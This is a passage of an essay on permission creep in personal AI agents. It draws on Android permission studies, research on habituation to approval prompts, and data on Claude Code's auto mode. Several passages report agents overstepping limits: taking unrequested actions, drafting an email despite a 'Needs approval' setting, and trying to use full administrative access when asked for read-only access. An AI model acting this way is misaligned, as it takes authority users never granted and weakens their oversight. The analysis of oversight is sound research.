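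With Android 6, released in October 2015, Google moved the permission request to the moment an app first needs the permission. A map app asks for the user's location when she opens it, and she can refuse without losing the app. Apple's iOS already worked this way for some kinds of data.

Google sorted the Android permissions it classes as dangerous into groups, such as contacts, location and text messages. Once a user has allowed one permission in a group, Android grants the others whenever the app requests them, without asking again. In *Silent Consent, Persistent Risk* (2026), Akanji, Egele and Stringhini explain that Google presented this as a way to avoid tiring people with prompts.

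Android 11 added one-time permissions, which allow access once, after which the app must request it again. It also began removing permissions from apps that people had stopped using.

| Design | Does she see the specific power? | Can she refuse at little cost? | Must she act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install screen, before Android 6 | Yes, in a list with the others | No, she loses the app | Yes |
| Update with a new permission, before Android 6 | Yes | Not really, she has to keep the old version | Yes |
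| First-use prompt, from Android 6 | Usually only the group | Usually | Yes |
| Update with a new permission in an allowed group, from Android 6 | No | No, she can only switch off the whole group later | No |
| One-time grant, from Android 11 | Usually only the group | Usually | Yes, each time |

Google therefore improved the first-use prompt, which now comes fairly close to a decision point, although it names a whole group of permissions when the app may need only one. But Google also removed a later prompt, so users have no decision point when an update adds another permission from the same group.

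### Asking early for later

Under the old design, an app could not update automatically when a new version requested more permissions, because each user had to approve that version by hand. A developer who might want the contact list next year therefore had a reason to ask for it today. Most developers got into the habit of requesting permissions early, according to Calciati, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2020) in *Automatically Granted Permissions in Android apps*.

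*Android Permissions Demystified* (2011) suggests that most apps requested few or no permissions they didn't need. Felt, Chin and colleagues built a tool that works out from an app's code which permissions it could need and compares them with the ones it requests. They applied it to 940 apps and found that about a third requested unnecessary permissions. More than half of those apps requested only one, and 6% requested more than four.

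Felt and colleagues attribute much of the excess in permission requests to developers' confusion. Google's documentation listed permission requirements for 78 functions, but their tests found 1,259 that required permissions. Of the apps that requested camera permission unnecessarily, 81% only opened the phone's camera app, which takes the picture under its own permission. Other developers had copied bad advice from message boards or forgotten to remove a permission they had added for testing.

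Agent developers have a similar reason to ask early, because under Google's Gmail rules an app that requests both reading and sending access at the start doesn't need a second consent screen later. The developer loses little by asking for both, since the user is already on the consent screen and wants to finish connecting her account.

### How few people read the list

The install screen could have restrained developers if users had read it. In *Android Permissions* (2012), Felt, Ha and colleagues surveyed 308 Android users online, and 17.5% said they had looked at the permissions the last time they installed an app.

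People often exaggerate how careful they are, so the laboratory study checked directly whether participants looked at permissions. After participants installed a coupon app on their own phones, the researchers asked them what the previous screen had contained. Of the 24 people whose answers counted, four had looked at the list of permissions. Ten knew the list existed but hadn't looked at it this time, and ten didn't know it existed. Three of those who knew about the list said they used to read it but had stopped.

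Respondents' understanding of permissions was worse. Only eight of 302 survey respondents correctly answered all three multiple-choice questions about what a permission allows. An answer that missed one correct choice counted as wrong, though, and about half of the answers were at least partly right. Some mistakes would still matter a good deal for an agent. Fewer than half of the people asked about "Read calendar events" answered correctly, and about one in nine thought it also let the app add events.

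Labels caused some of the errors. Android listed the permission to make phone calls under the heading "Services that cost you money", and nearly a third of respondents concluded the app could charge purchases to their credit card. Users may similarly misunderstand an agent company that sorts actions into "low-risk" and "high-risk", because they have to guess what the company considers a risk.

A fifth of the laboratory participants could describe a specific time they had cancelled an installation because of the permissions. Felt and colleagues thought this minority might protect other users by writing reviews, which 71% of survey respondents said they had consulted before their last download. An app requests the same permissions from everyone, so one careful reviewer can warn thousands of people.

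### Growth that users approved

In *Permission Evolution in the Android Ecosystem*, Wei, Gomez and colleagues followed 237 popular apps through 1,703 versions, covering at least three years of each app's life. Over that time, developers added permissions 857 times and removed them 183 times. Only 14 of the additions resulted from changes in Android. About two-thirds of the increases included at least one dangerous permission.

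Many of these apps also requested more permissions than they used. A quarter did so throughout, and another 19.6% started to as they added permissions. About 12% requested too many at first but later dropped the excess. The sample probably overstates how fast a typical app adds permissions, since Wei and colleagues chose popular apps that had kept releasing new versions, and such apps tend to gain features.

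This growth happened under Android's old design, which held back any update that requested a new dangerous permission until the user approved it. Users had therefore formally agreed to each expansion. Their approval probably meant little, because most didn't read permission screens and refusing meant giving up future improvements. Asking users to approve each update to an agent should have the same result if they can refuse the new power only by refusing the update.

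### Growth that nobody had to approve

After Android 6, apps could gain some new permissions without the user's approval. Calciati and colleagues showed this with an open-source app that reads users' contacts to remind them of birthdays. They wrote an update that also requested the list of the user's accounts, such as Facebook and Google, and sent that list to their own server. Android granted the new permission without asking the user, because it was in the same group as the permission to read contacts, which the user had already granted.

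They then examined 2,865,553 releases of real apps. In ApkPure, an independent app store, about 17% of apps had at some point requested a dangerous permission that Android would grant automatically. In AndroZoo, a much larger research archive, the figure was about 7%. The apps' code used at least 56% of these permissions.

The two percentages overstate how many apps gained a new power. Among the 2,135 ApkPure apps, 1,322 had asked to read the phone's storage when they could already write to it, as had 39,737 of the 55,442 AndroZoo apps. Calciati and colleagues acknowledge that an app that can write to storage can read it anyway. Some of these apps may also have gained other powers, but the share that silently gained a new one is probably well below 17%.

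Still, some of the individual cases are bad. The developer of Good Habit, a quiz game meant to teach children good manners, released a version that could list the accounts on the phone. Two days later the developer released another that could read the contacts and uploaded all of them to an outside server as soon as it started. A keyboard app with more than 100 million installations gained access to the call log and contained code that sent it to the company, although this code was hard to trigger. Calciati and colleagues picked the most suspicious apps for close inspection, so these cases don't show how common such abuse is.

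In 2026, Akanji and colleagues checked whether the problem still existed by installing test apps on phones running Android 16, allowing one permission and then updating each app to request a related one. In all nine permission groups they tested, Android granted the second permission without a prompt or a notice. They also compared versions of 2.24 million apps released between 2013 and 2025 and found that 17% had added a permission from a group in which they already had one.

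This figure needs the same caution as the earlier ones because storage, location and phone permissions make up 94.5% of the cases. For about 23% of the apps, the two versions also came from different app stores, so no user may have received one as an update to the other. The yearly count fell from about 22,000 apps around 2016 to between 500 and 2,700 from 2022 to 2024, which suggests that the practice has become much rarer. The apps that still do it add more permissions at a time.

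Part of the decline followed a change in the permission groups. In 2018 Google moved call logs from the phone group into their own group, and its app store restricted which apps could use call logs and text messages. By 2020, silent additions of these permissions had fallen by 80% from their 2017 level. The two measures came close together, so nobody can say how much each contributed, but they suggest that a company can reduce creep considerably by defining its categories more narrowly.

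Malware accounts for only a small part of the growth. Antivirus programs flagged fewer than 2% of the apps that had expanded within a group. Flagged apps expanded somewhat more often than others, but most of the difference disappeared once Akanji and colleagues allowed for how many permissions each app requested.

Users can also find it hard to reverse this growth. On Android 16, a user can let an app see only her photos. If an update adds access to videos, Android grants it, and the settings menu then has a single switch for both, so she can't revoke access to her videos without also revoking access to her photos. Akanji and colleagues call this a one-way ratchet. Someone who wants an agent to read her calendar but not her files may face the same choice if both come through one connector.

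Permission groups spare people many questions, and Calciati and colleagues note that most users prefer them to the old system. The harm comes from putting powers with very different risks in one group. For example, an app that reads text messages to pick up login codes can later gain the power to send messages, which may cost the user money or deceive her friends.

### Use that nobody sees

An app's permissions can stay the same while it uses them in ways the user didn't expect. Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (*Android Permissions Remystified*, 2015) gave 36 people modified Android phones to use as their own for a week. The phones recorded each time an app used a permission, and sometimes took a screenshot. They logged 27 million requests, 75.1% of which occurred when the app was out of sight or the screen was off.

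Most of those requests were harmless, such as checks on whether the phone was online. But apps requested the most sensitive data and actions, including location, text messages and browsing history, about 213 times an hour for each person. Android displayed an icon when an app used the phone's GPS, but apps could also locate people in other ways, and the icon appeared for only 0.04% of location requests.

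At the end of the week, participants looked at screenshots from their own phones and learned which data an app had requested at that moment. Thirty of the 36 would have blocked at least one request, and the group as a whole would have blocked 149 of 423, or 35%. They objected to 29% of requests from apps they could see and 43% from apps running in the background. In about half of the refusals, the person thought the app didn't need the data, and one said, "I don't know why my alarm clock needs to know where I am."

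The 35% may overestimate how much people would really refuse. Saying no in a survey has no consequences, whereas blocking a request on a phone can stop an app from working. Wijesekera and colleagues also acknowledge that participants might have allowed more if they had understood why an app requested the data.

They concluded that asking about every request was impossible and that asking only the first time was inadequate, because a person may agree when the request makes sense and then be surprised when the app keeps using the permission in other circumstances. Android 6 adopted first-use prompts six months later. A later field study by researchers in Porto and Cambridge, including Beresford, examined the automatic approvals that follow a first answer. It collected 65,261 decisions from 93 people and found a strong mismatch between what apps did and what users expected.

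The tap on the train has the same weakness. The user agreed to move one call while she was looking at it, and the agent has since moved meetings while she was asleep, travelling or busy.

Wijesekera and colleagues suggested asking again when the circumstances change. They could predict fairly well which requests a particular person would refuse, using details such as which app made the request and whether that app was visible. *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions* (2017) develops this into a model that prompts the user only when the circumstances of a request differ from those of earlier requests by the same app for the same data. An agent built this way might reschedule routine calls without asking, but ask before it first reschedules a meeting with a lawyer. The user would then depend on the software to detect that a meeting with a lawyer is different.

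### Telling people what their apps had done

If people keep permissions because they don't know how apps use them, telling them should change which permissions they keep. Almuhimedi, Schaub and colleagues (2015), in *Your Location has been Shared 5,398 Times!*, tested this with 23 people on their own Android phones over 22 days. In the first week, the researchers only recorded what the apps did. In the second, participants had a permission manager, a menu for switching off individual permissions for each app. In the last eight days, they also received a daily message about how often apps had accessed their location, contacts, calendar or call log.

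Each message showed how many apps had received the participant's data and how many times, and named three of the apps. One read, "Your location has been shared 5,398 times" (Spice, 2015, *Study Shows People Act To Protect Privacy*). After seeing the messages, 95% of the participants reviewed their permissions, and 58% of them restricted some further. They had already had the permission manager for a week, so a lack of controls can't explain why they hadn't acted sooner.

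This is some of the most direct evidence available that people leave unwanted permissions in place, but the study can't establish how many do. It was small and short and had no control group. The messages also pushed people towards restricting access. They highlighted the button for changing settings, and the researchers worded the alternative, "Keep sharing my location", to draw attention to what the person would lose. A neutral question might have led fewer people to restrict anything.

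Notices about new permissions would probably be infrequent enough to tolerate. Akanji and colleagues wrote a small program that compares an app's permissions before and after each update and notifies the user if Android has silently granted a new one. On one phone with 214 apps, it found 23 such additions by 13 apps in 96 days, or about one notice every four days. Three of the apps had more than a billion installations each. The researchers showed that such notices are technically possible, but they didn't test whether people would read them or act on them.

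### How much of this applies to agents

The findings on permission groups should apply to agents fairly directly, because agent companies use much the same design. A user who accepts "Allow low-risk actions" has approved a category whose contents OpenAI decides. If the company adds an action to the category, or a connector gains a new action that fits it, she may get no more warning than an Android user whose birthday app gains the ability to list her accounts. Narrower categories should help with agents too.

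People probably overlook lists of permissions when they set up an agent, as they did when installing apps, because they want to start using the software. But the 17% figure comes from phones in 2011 and doesn't measure how many people read an agent's set-up screen. There is separate evidence on how carefully people read the prompts an agent sends while it works.

The refusal rates are only an analogy for personal agents. Participants often rejected a request because it had nothing to do with the app's purpose, and an alarm clock's purpose is easy to state. A personal agent is supposed to help with almost anything, so almost any access can look relevant. A user who would never give her contacts to a flashlight app may see nothing odd in giving them to an agent, even if the agent doesn't currently need them.

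For a similar reason, researchers can't measure whether agents request more permissions than they need, as they did for apps. A tool can work out which permissions an app needs because the app's code limits what it can do, but an agent's needs depend on requests that nobody has written yet. How long a permission has gone unused could serve as a rough substitute. The calendar user's agent hasn't touched her files since November. That is a good reason to ask whether it still needs access to them, but not proof that it doesn't, since she might ask it to find a document tomorrow.

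Phone permissions also have fairly fixed meanings. Permission to send text messages covers the same operation after a year as on the first day, although the app may use it differently. But an agent with permission to send email can write whatever it judges useful, and what it judges useful changes as it remembers more about the user or as the company improves the underlying model, even if the list of permissions stays the same.

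A program like the one Akanji and colleagues wrote would therefore miss most of the growth in the calendar user's record. Of the nine permissions she never decided on, only the permission to answer invitations came from an update, and the others came from defaults, bundles, taps, logins, a remark and a schedule that restarted. An agent company would have to compare what the agent may do now with what the user last agreed to, whatever caused the difference.

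Reviews would help with only some of these. A journalist can check an agent's default settings and connectors because they are usually the same for everyone with the same kind of account. TechRadar's report on Claude's email replies, for example, warned other users. But no reviewer can warn the calendar user about her combination of twelve permissions, because only she has built it up.

Telling users what their agent has done is promising, but a plain count may have less effect than it did on phones. Most people did not know that their apps were checking their location thousands of times, and many saw no benefit in it. The calendar user knows that her agent moves meetings, and she likes it, so a message that it moved forty last month might only reassure her. She would learn more from being told that three of those meetings were with people she had never met, and that the only change she had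 ever looked at was to a call with her accountant.

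## Checking whether approval prompts are real decisions

An approval prompt can meet all three conditions for a decision point without the user making a decision, because she may approve it without reading it. How often this happens matters because agent makers rely on prompts for much of the control they promise.

### Habituation

**Habituation** is the decline in a person's attention to a repeated message. It is a form of learning and is usually useful, since nobody could work if they had to re-examine every familiar sight. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) explains that the brain forms a model of a message at first sight and compares later messages with it. If they seem to match, the person responds to the model and pays less attention to the message itself. The comparison is unconscious, so a user who has resolved to read every prompt may still stop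 taking them in.

An agent's prompt to move a lunch can look almost identical to its prompt to send out a client's file, so a user may approve the second without noticing the difference. In a 2013 experiment that Vance and colleagues cite, people saw the same dialog box many times in quick succession, and only 14% noticed immediately when its text changed.

Vance and colleagues also tested habituation outside the laboratory. For three weeks, 102 students downloaded apps to their own phones from a store the researchers had secretly built. The students had instructions to refuse any app that requested one of four permissions, such as charging purchases to their credit card, and had passed a quiz on those permissions. At first they refused 87% of such apps. By the end, students whose warnings always looked the same refused 55%, while those whose warnings kept changing appearance refused 76%.

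The students saw fewer than five warnings on an average weekday, far fewer than a busy agent could generate. Some of the decline may have been reasonable, because none of the risky apps did any damage and the students may have concluded that the warnings meant little. An agent's user comes to the same conclusion after a hundred harmless prompts.

Habituation can also start before an agent sends its first prompt. *The Fog of Warnings* (2025) describes how people who have learned to dismiss ordinary notifications can pay less attention to security warnings they have never seen before. The effect was smaller when the warnings looked different from notifications or required a different response, so an approval card that looks and works like other pop-ups on a phone is more exposed to it.

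### What users of Claude Code do with prompts

The largest body of data on agent prompts comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026), users approved 97% of its permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans it presented for approval.

Most of the prompts were probably for safe, routine commands, and a careful user would approve nearly all of those too, so the 97% doesn't by itself show that people had stopped reading. The contrast with plans is more informative, because people using the same product respond very differently to a different kind of question. But people may reject a plan because they want the work done another way, so the 39% doesn't measure how many plans were dangerous or how carefully people read them.

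Many users had arranged to see fewer prompts. In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users, who run Claude Code in a terminal, had written a standing rule that let some commands run without a prompt. By Anthropic's count, 5% allowed any command, and another 43% allowed programming languages such as Python to run freely, which is nearly as broad because a program can do almost anything. The share with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Also, 62% had either used a mode that bypasses prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with prompts bypassed.

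Writing a permission rule by hand is more deliberate than tapping a button, although the person writing it may not realize how much "allow Python" covers. "Don't ask again" is harder to interpret. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), a study of 16 people who use AI agents, 13 said they chose "Always Allow" just to dismiss prompts, and only three said they read prompts carefully. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that prompts a company adds to limit an agent can lead users to grant it standing permissions to make the prompts stop.

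People describe themselves as more careful than this. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, about a fifth said they approved by default, and a third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after the requests kept looking alike.

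### The dangerous command

Anthropic tested whether people would catch a bad request by hiring 1,053 professional testers through a research company for a coding study. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Nothing dangerous would run, whatever the tester pressed.

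Only 143 testers (13.6%) stopped the command. The share was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

That decline fits habituation well, but each tester faced only one dangerous prompt, so the figures compare different people instead of following the same people as they tire. Anthropic doesn't report how it chose when each tester would see that prompt. If the timing was random, the number of earlier prompts is the most likely explanation for the decline. Otherwise, the late group could have included more people who reached a fiftieth prompt because they click quickly.

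The testers also had little to lose. People working in a test environment may assume they can't break anything, and would probably take more care with their own files. But people usually try harder when they know they are being evaluated, and professional testers should understand commands better than most people.

About 83% of testers missed the command even early in the session, so habituation during the session can't explain most of the failures. Some testers may have already been used to such prompts, and others may have read the command without understanding it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 reports of incidents involving agents and files, classes 31 as uninformative approval. A prompt may show a short, routine-looking command that starts a script, and that script can do anything its author wrote into it. In 80 of the reports, users had let the agent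 act without prompts.

Even people who make an effort can fail to check the right thing. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants oversaw an agent's work on code. They kept running tests and inspecting the output, but never produced the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect, and sometimes misread the evidence they had. Even if an agent maker prevented habituation, the prompt would still have to contain what a person needs to judge the request.

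### Prompts in plain language

The tester study provides little direct evidence about someone deciding whether her agent may answer an invitation, because its prompts contained commands and hers would name a person and a date. Yan (2026) studied prompts much closer to hers in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* The 113 participants, all Americans outside the software industry, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and errands. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for its tasks and seven went beyond them.

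One group had to approve or refuse all 18 actions. Another saw only the 10 that an automatic reviewer referred to them, including all seven unrequested ones. The third group first set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. For each unrequested action, the table gives the share of prompts that people approved.

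| Unrequested action | Asked about everything | Automatic review first | Own standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm a flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
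| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| All seven | 40% | 46% | 67% |

These people were clearly reading at least some of the prompts. In the first group, nearly everyone approved a harmless phone call, but four in five refused to announce their travels publicly. They spent an average of about eight seconds on each action. An approval wasn't necessarily a mistake, since Yan counted every action outside the assigned tasks as unrequested, and a person can reasonably want some of them.

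So plainly worded prompts can produce something like a decision when a person sees 18 of them in one sitting. Yan's participants didn't have time to get as used to the prompts as the students with the app store did over three weeks, and they had no money or messages of their own at stake. Someone who has used a personal agent for a year probably understands its prompts better than the testers understood theirs, but has seen far more of them than Yan's participants did.

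The results for the group with standing rules are the most surprising. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most decisions for later, and then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. That column covers only actions that a participant's rule had turned into a prompt, so it isn't a clean comparison with the other two. But it includes 56 cases in which a participant had said before the exercise that the assistant should never take that action. Participants approved 24 of those 56 when the prompt appeared during the day's tasks.

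It isn't obvious which answer represents what the person wanted. She may have learned something from the context that changed her mind, or she may have agreed because it was the quickest way to get on with her day. The difference between the two answers shows that an approval given during a task is weak evidence of what the same person would choose at a calmer moment.

### A check in place of the prompt

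Anthropic responded to its data by prompting users less often. From 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans started in auto mode, in which an automatic check replaces most prompts. The check allows safe actions and blocks risky ones, and when an action is blocked, Claude looks for another route or asks the user. In an update on 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on those plans.

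The change is based on a comparison using the 1,053 dangerous commands from the tester study. The check blocked 937 of them, or 89%, including 800 that a tester had approved. Testers caught only six that the check missed. The check's performance didn't decline as sessions grew longer.

The comparison doesn't include how many harmless commands the check would have blocked under the same conditions. A check that blocked everything would score 100%, but it would make the product useless. Anthropic describes companies using auto mode every day, and they evidently don't find it useless.

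Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users had picked their own mode, so the groups may have differed in other ways, including how risky their work was. Still, auto mode did better in both comparisons, and it is plausible that an automated check, which isn't subject to fatigue, stops more harmful actions than a person who approves nearly everything.

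The evidence is weaker for the October extension because all the published data concern Claude Code, while people use the other Claude apps for email, calendars and documents. Deleting a database is dangerous whoever does it, but the danger of declining a Friday meeting depends on whether it is with someone important, such as the user's biggest client, and a check may not have that information.

Changing the default also granted authority. Anthropic notified people who had never picked a permission mode, then started their new sessions in auto mode. These users didn't have to act, so the change fails the third condition for a decision point. People who had set a different default, and so had already shown an interest in the setting, might instead get a one-time question about whether to switch, which comes much closer to a real choice.

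A user may not know which actions an automatic check has approved for her. For *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026. The Claude chatbot offered three settings for each permission: "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked". With "Needs approval" selected, Claude created an email draft without asking, and when they asked why, it replied that it had inferred permission from their request. They found no way to prevent this except to block the tool. They conclude that commercial agents tend to give users either a great many prompts or automatic review that users can barely see or control.

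### Predicting what the user would allow

A company could also replace prompts by predicting the user's answers. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a program built to do this for one kind of permission, sharing personal data with the tools an agent uses.

The researchers first recruited 205 Americans online and asked them to imagine training a personal assistant. Each participant answered 20 permission requests in areas such as travel, health and finance. They could tell the assistant to always share the data, share it this time but ask again, withhold it this time but ask again, or never share it. A quarter of the requests included data the task didn't need, and every request carried a warning that this could happen.

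Participants tended to share too much, and 97% of them shared unnecessary data at least once. When they mistakenly believed a piece of data was necessary, they shared it 78% of the time. They chose "always share" for 56% of requests about entertainment but 22% of those about finance. Many people made consistent choices within an area, and their choices were similar to one another's.

The program predicts a person's choice from her earlier decisions, what she has said about herself, and the choices of similar people. It was right 85.1% of the time. Without her earlier decisions, it was right 66.9% of the time, and her answers to one to four of the assistant's tasks added 10.8 percentage points.

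About 69% of the decisions in the test allowed sharing, so always approving would have been right about 69% of the time. With no past decisions to work from, the program was slightly less accurate than that, though it correctly refused some requests. The approach is promising because a few past decisions improved the program's accuracy. When the program answered only if it was very confident, its accuracy rose to 94.4%, but it left about three-quarters of requests to the user.

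The mistakes matter more than the average accuracy. When participants had refused to share something, the program shared it anyway 15.2% of the time. It was right about payment details only 59% of the time, and its errors there were usually withholding details that the person would have shared. Withholding is safer than oversharing, but it makes the assistant less useful because it can't complete tasks such as paying for a train ticket.

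A more basic gap in the test is that Wu and colleagues scored the program only on its predictions of firm preferences, the decisions that participants had marked "always" or "never". On average, participants chose "always" for about 34% of requests and "never" for about 11%, so the score left out more than half of their answers, which were instructions to ask again.

### Whether a predicted permission is the user's

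A good human assistant also predicts what his employer would say, and nobody thinks he lacks authority when he guesses correctly. Much the same is true under agency law. Similarly, suppose an agent shows its user the question "May I use your past answers to decide what to share?" She can refuse and still keep the agent, and she says yes. The agent's later predictions then carry out her decision, and she has accepted that they will occasionally be wrong.

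Without such a decision, a prediction that the user would agree is only an estimate of hypothetical consent, which Simmons doesn't count as consent. The prediction is also based partly on other people's behavior. Most users with her habits may share their travel plans with a booking site, but their choices can't give anyone permission to share hers.

Her own past approvals are an uncertain guide too. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or a deadline, and that software shouldn't treat them as a stable preference. If users approve 97% of requests with little thought, a program that learns from those approvals can match their behavior without identifying what they want.

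This problem is worst for new powers. A program trained on the calendar user's answers about rescheduling would probably predict that she would also approve automatic replies, although she has never been asked about them.

### What an automatic check leaves undecided

There is a strong case for replacing approval prompts with automated checks to keep single actions safe. People are more likely to have just approved fifty other requests, or to have switched the prompts off, than to be reading each request attentively. Automated checks can also save people's attention for the few requests that deserve it.

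But checking whether an action is harmful doesn't establish whether the user wanted to delegate that kind of action. None of the nine undecided permissions in the calendar user's record has caused any known harm, so a reliable check would allow nearly everything the agent does under them without her finding out. As the check improves, she sees fewer prompts and has fewer chances to discover what her agent can do.

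Defenders of automatic checks can fairly reply that most approval prompts don't lead to real decisions either. The card in August named one call, and she approved it on a train. If people don't decide anything when they tap, they lose little when the prompt is removed. But some prompts do lead to real decisions. In Yan's first group, the four in five who refused to announce their travels were protecting something they cared about, and many harm checks would have let the post through.

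Checks can also compare an agent's action with what the user asked for. In one case inside Anthropic, someone had asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, and Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control. Auto mode blocked the action because it went well beyond the request. This protects the user when an agent exceeds its task, but it helps less when the task is vague. A standing request to "keep my week manageable" could justify moving meetings, declining invitations and cancelling lunches. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to working systems themselves.

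Approval prompts, like other checks that judge actions one at a time, can also miss a forbidden sequence of actions. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that an action can be acceptable on its own and still complete something the user had forbidden. Giving an agent permission to both read and send email creates this risk.

Referring doubtful cases to the user doesn't fully solve this, because the referral is another prompt. The automatic reviewer in Yan's experiment flagged all seven unrequested actions, but participants still approved 46% of them. If the agent doesn't refer a case, the user may find out too late. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a classification of incidents, reports that more autonomous agents often return control only after they have begun or finished a consequential action.

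Users are unlikely to notice that they have lost control. Yan's participants reported high control under all three arrangements, including the one in which they let the most unrequested actions through. A prompt at least leaves a dated record of the user's click, which the user can later examine and disown. When an automated check approves an action, the log contains the agent's request and the software's verdict, and the permission record has no entry for the user's decision.

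## Telling earned trust from drift

People extend trust to human assistants without a formal decision. A new assistant drafts letters for a month before his employer lets him send them, and a year later he sends most of them without showing her. Nobody would call that permission creep, because her experience of his work is a better guide than a form signed on his first day. By the same argument, the calendar user has spent a year learning what her agent does well. If she had settled all twelve permissions on 3 April, she would have done so before seeing the agent move a meeting.

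This objection is largely right about forms. But it assumes that the user's trust grew because of what she saw the agent do, which is doubtful for some of her permissions.

### Trust that fits what a machine can do

Lee and See's *Trust in automation* defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help someone achieve her goals when the outcome is uncertain and she is vulnerable. It reviews research on systems such as autopilots and industrial controls, which people have trusted both too much and too little. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in after its navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Some paper mill operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

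Trust is well **calibrated** when it matches what the system can do. It has **functional specificity** when a person trusts some of the system's functions more than others. By October the calendar user had seen her agent reschedule calls for nearly two months. That was good evidence of how well it rescheduled calls, but much weaker evidence of how well it would answer invitations, which requires knowing whom she can risk disappointing. A human assistant who is tactful about moving a lunch will probably be tactful about declining one, because we know roughly which abilities tend to go together in people. We know less about which abilities go together in an agent, and its maker can change the underlying model overnight.

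Lee and See also distinguish trust, an attitude, from reliance, a behavior. People may rely on a system because they are busy, or avoid one they trust because switching it on takes too much effort. A standing permission is therefore weak evidence of trust, especially since people also keep settings out of inertia. A user's trust in an agent does not by itself authorize the agent to act.

Experience can also make people watch less closely. Parasuraman and Manzey, in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, found that complacency arises when other tasks compete for a person's attention, that it affects experts as well as beginners, and that simple practice or training doesn't eliminate it. A personal agent's user nearly always has other tasks, which is usually why she wanted the agent. If it performs well, she has less reason to check its work, so she learns less about it each month.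 After the agent has been moving her meetings for seven months, she may have checked only the first few weeks closely.

### What experienced users of Claude Code do

The best evidence that people learn to supervise agents differently, and don't just stop supervising them, comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). People with fewer than 50 sessions of Claude Code let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often. If a turn is the stretch from when Claude starts working to when it stops, people with around ten sessions interrupted 5% of turns, and more experienced users interrupted about 9%.

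Experienced users interrupt Claude more often than new users do, which suggests they haven't simply stopped paying attention. Anthropic explains that new users check each action in advance, while experienced users let Claude work and step in when something goes wrong. That seems plausible, since the most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to correct Claude or supply missing technical context. Users also approved nearly all of Claude Code's permission prompts, so they may lose little by watching the work instead of approving each action.

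Anthropic's follow-up study, *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), also suggests that people who delegate more to an agent often have good reason to. Across about 400,000 sessions, each prompt from users who appeared to be experts in the task led to about 12 actions by Claude, compared with five for novices. Sessions by people with at least intermediate knowledge ended in verified success, such as code that passed its tests, 28% to 33% of the time, compared with 15% for novices.

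The rise in interruptions could have occurred even if people made fewer corrections overall. Someone who approves every action can correct Claude by refusing a permission prompt, but someone using automatic approval has to interrupt it.

The interruption rate is also measured per turn, and turns differ in length. Suppose new users' turns contain five actions and experienced users' turns contain 12, as in the follow-up study. New users would then interrupt about once per 100 actions, and experienced users about 0.75 times. This calculation is only illustrative, because the follow-up study measured knowledge of the task, not time spent with Claude Code. But it shows that a higher interruption rate per turn can coincide with lighter supervision per action. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* concludes from the same figures that experienced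 users "don't intervene much more often".

The experienced users may also have differed from the others from the start. The comparison covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by mid-February averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may always have been more comfortable with automatic approval, and people who had a bad experience may have left. Anthropic adds that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input. It also notes that Claude Code started everyone on manual approval, so some of the shift may come from people switching to the setting they already preferred.

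Even if Anthropic's explanation is correct, it may not apply to an agent that manages a calendar. Programmers can run, test and review code before release, but users have no similar way to check whether an agent was right to decline an invitation, and a client who felt snubbed may never mention it. Anthropic warns that the shift may be slower, or take another form, where checking the work requires as much expertise as doing it.

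Half of Claude Code's turns last less than about 45 seconds, so its users are also often nearby while it works. Anthropic argues that good oversight means "being in a position to intervene when it matters". A person who is asleep is not in that position. The calendar user can usually intervene only afterward, by reading what the agent did.

The two groups also delegate different kinds of decisions. In the follow-up study, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of those about how to do it. Whether to accept an invitation is a decision about what to do, so the calendar user has handed over a kind of decision that programmers mostly kept.

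### How welcome steps can still do harm

A user might end up worse off even if the agent earned her trust at every step. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, cultures and governments serve people partly because they depend on people's work and participation. As AI replaces that participation, people could lose influence over all three, even if no AI system ever tries to seize power. The paper argues this about whole societies and doesn't measure it, but parts of the argument also make sense for one person with one agent.

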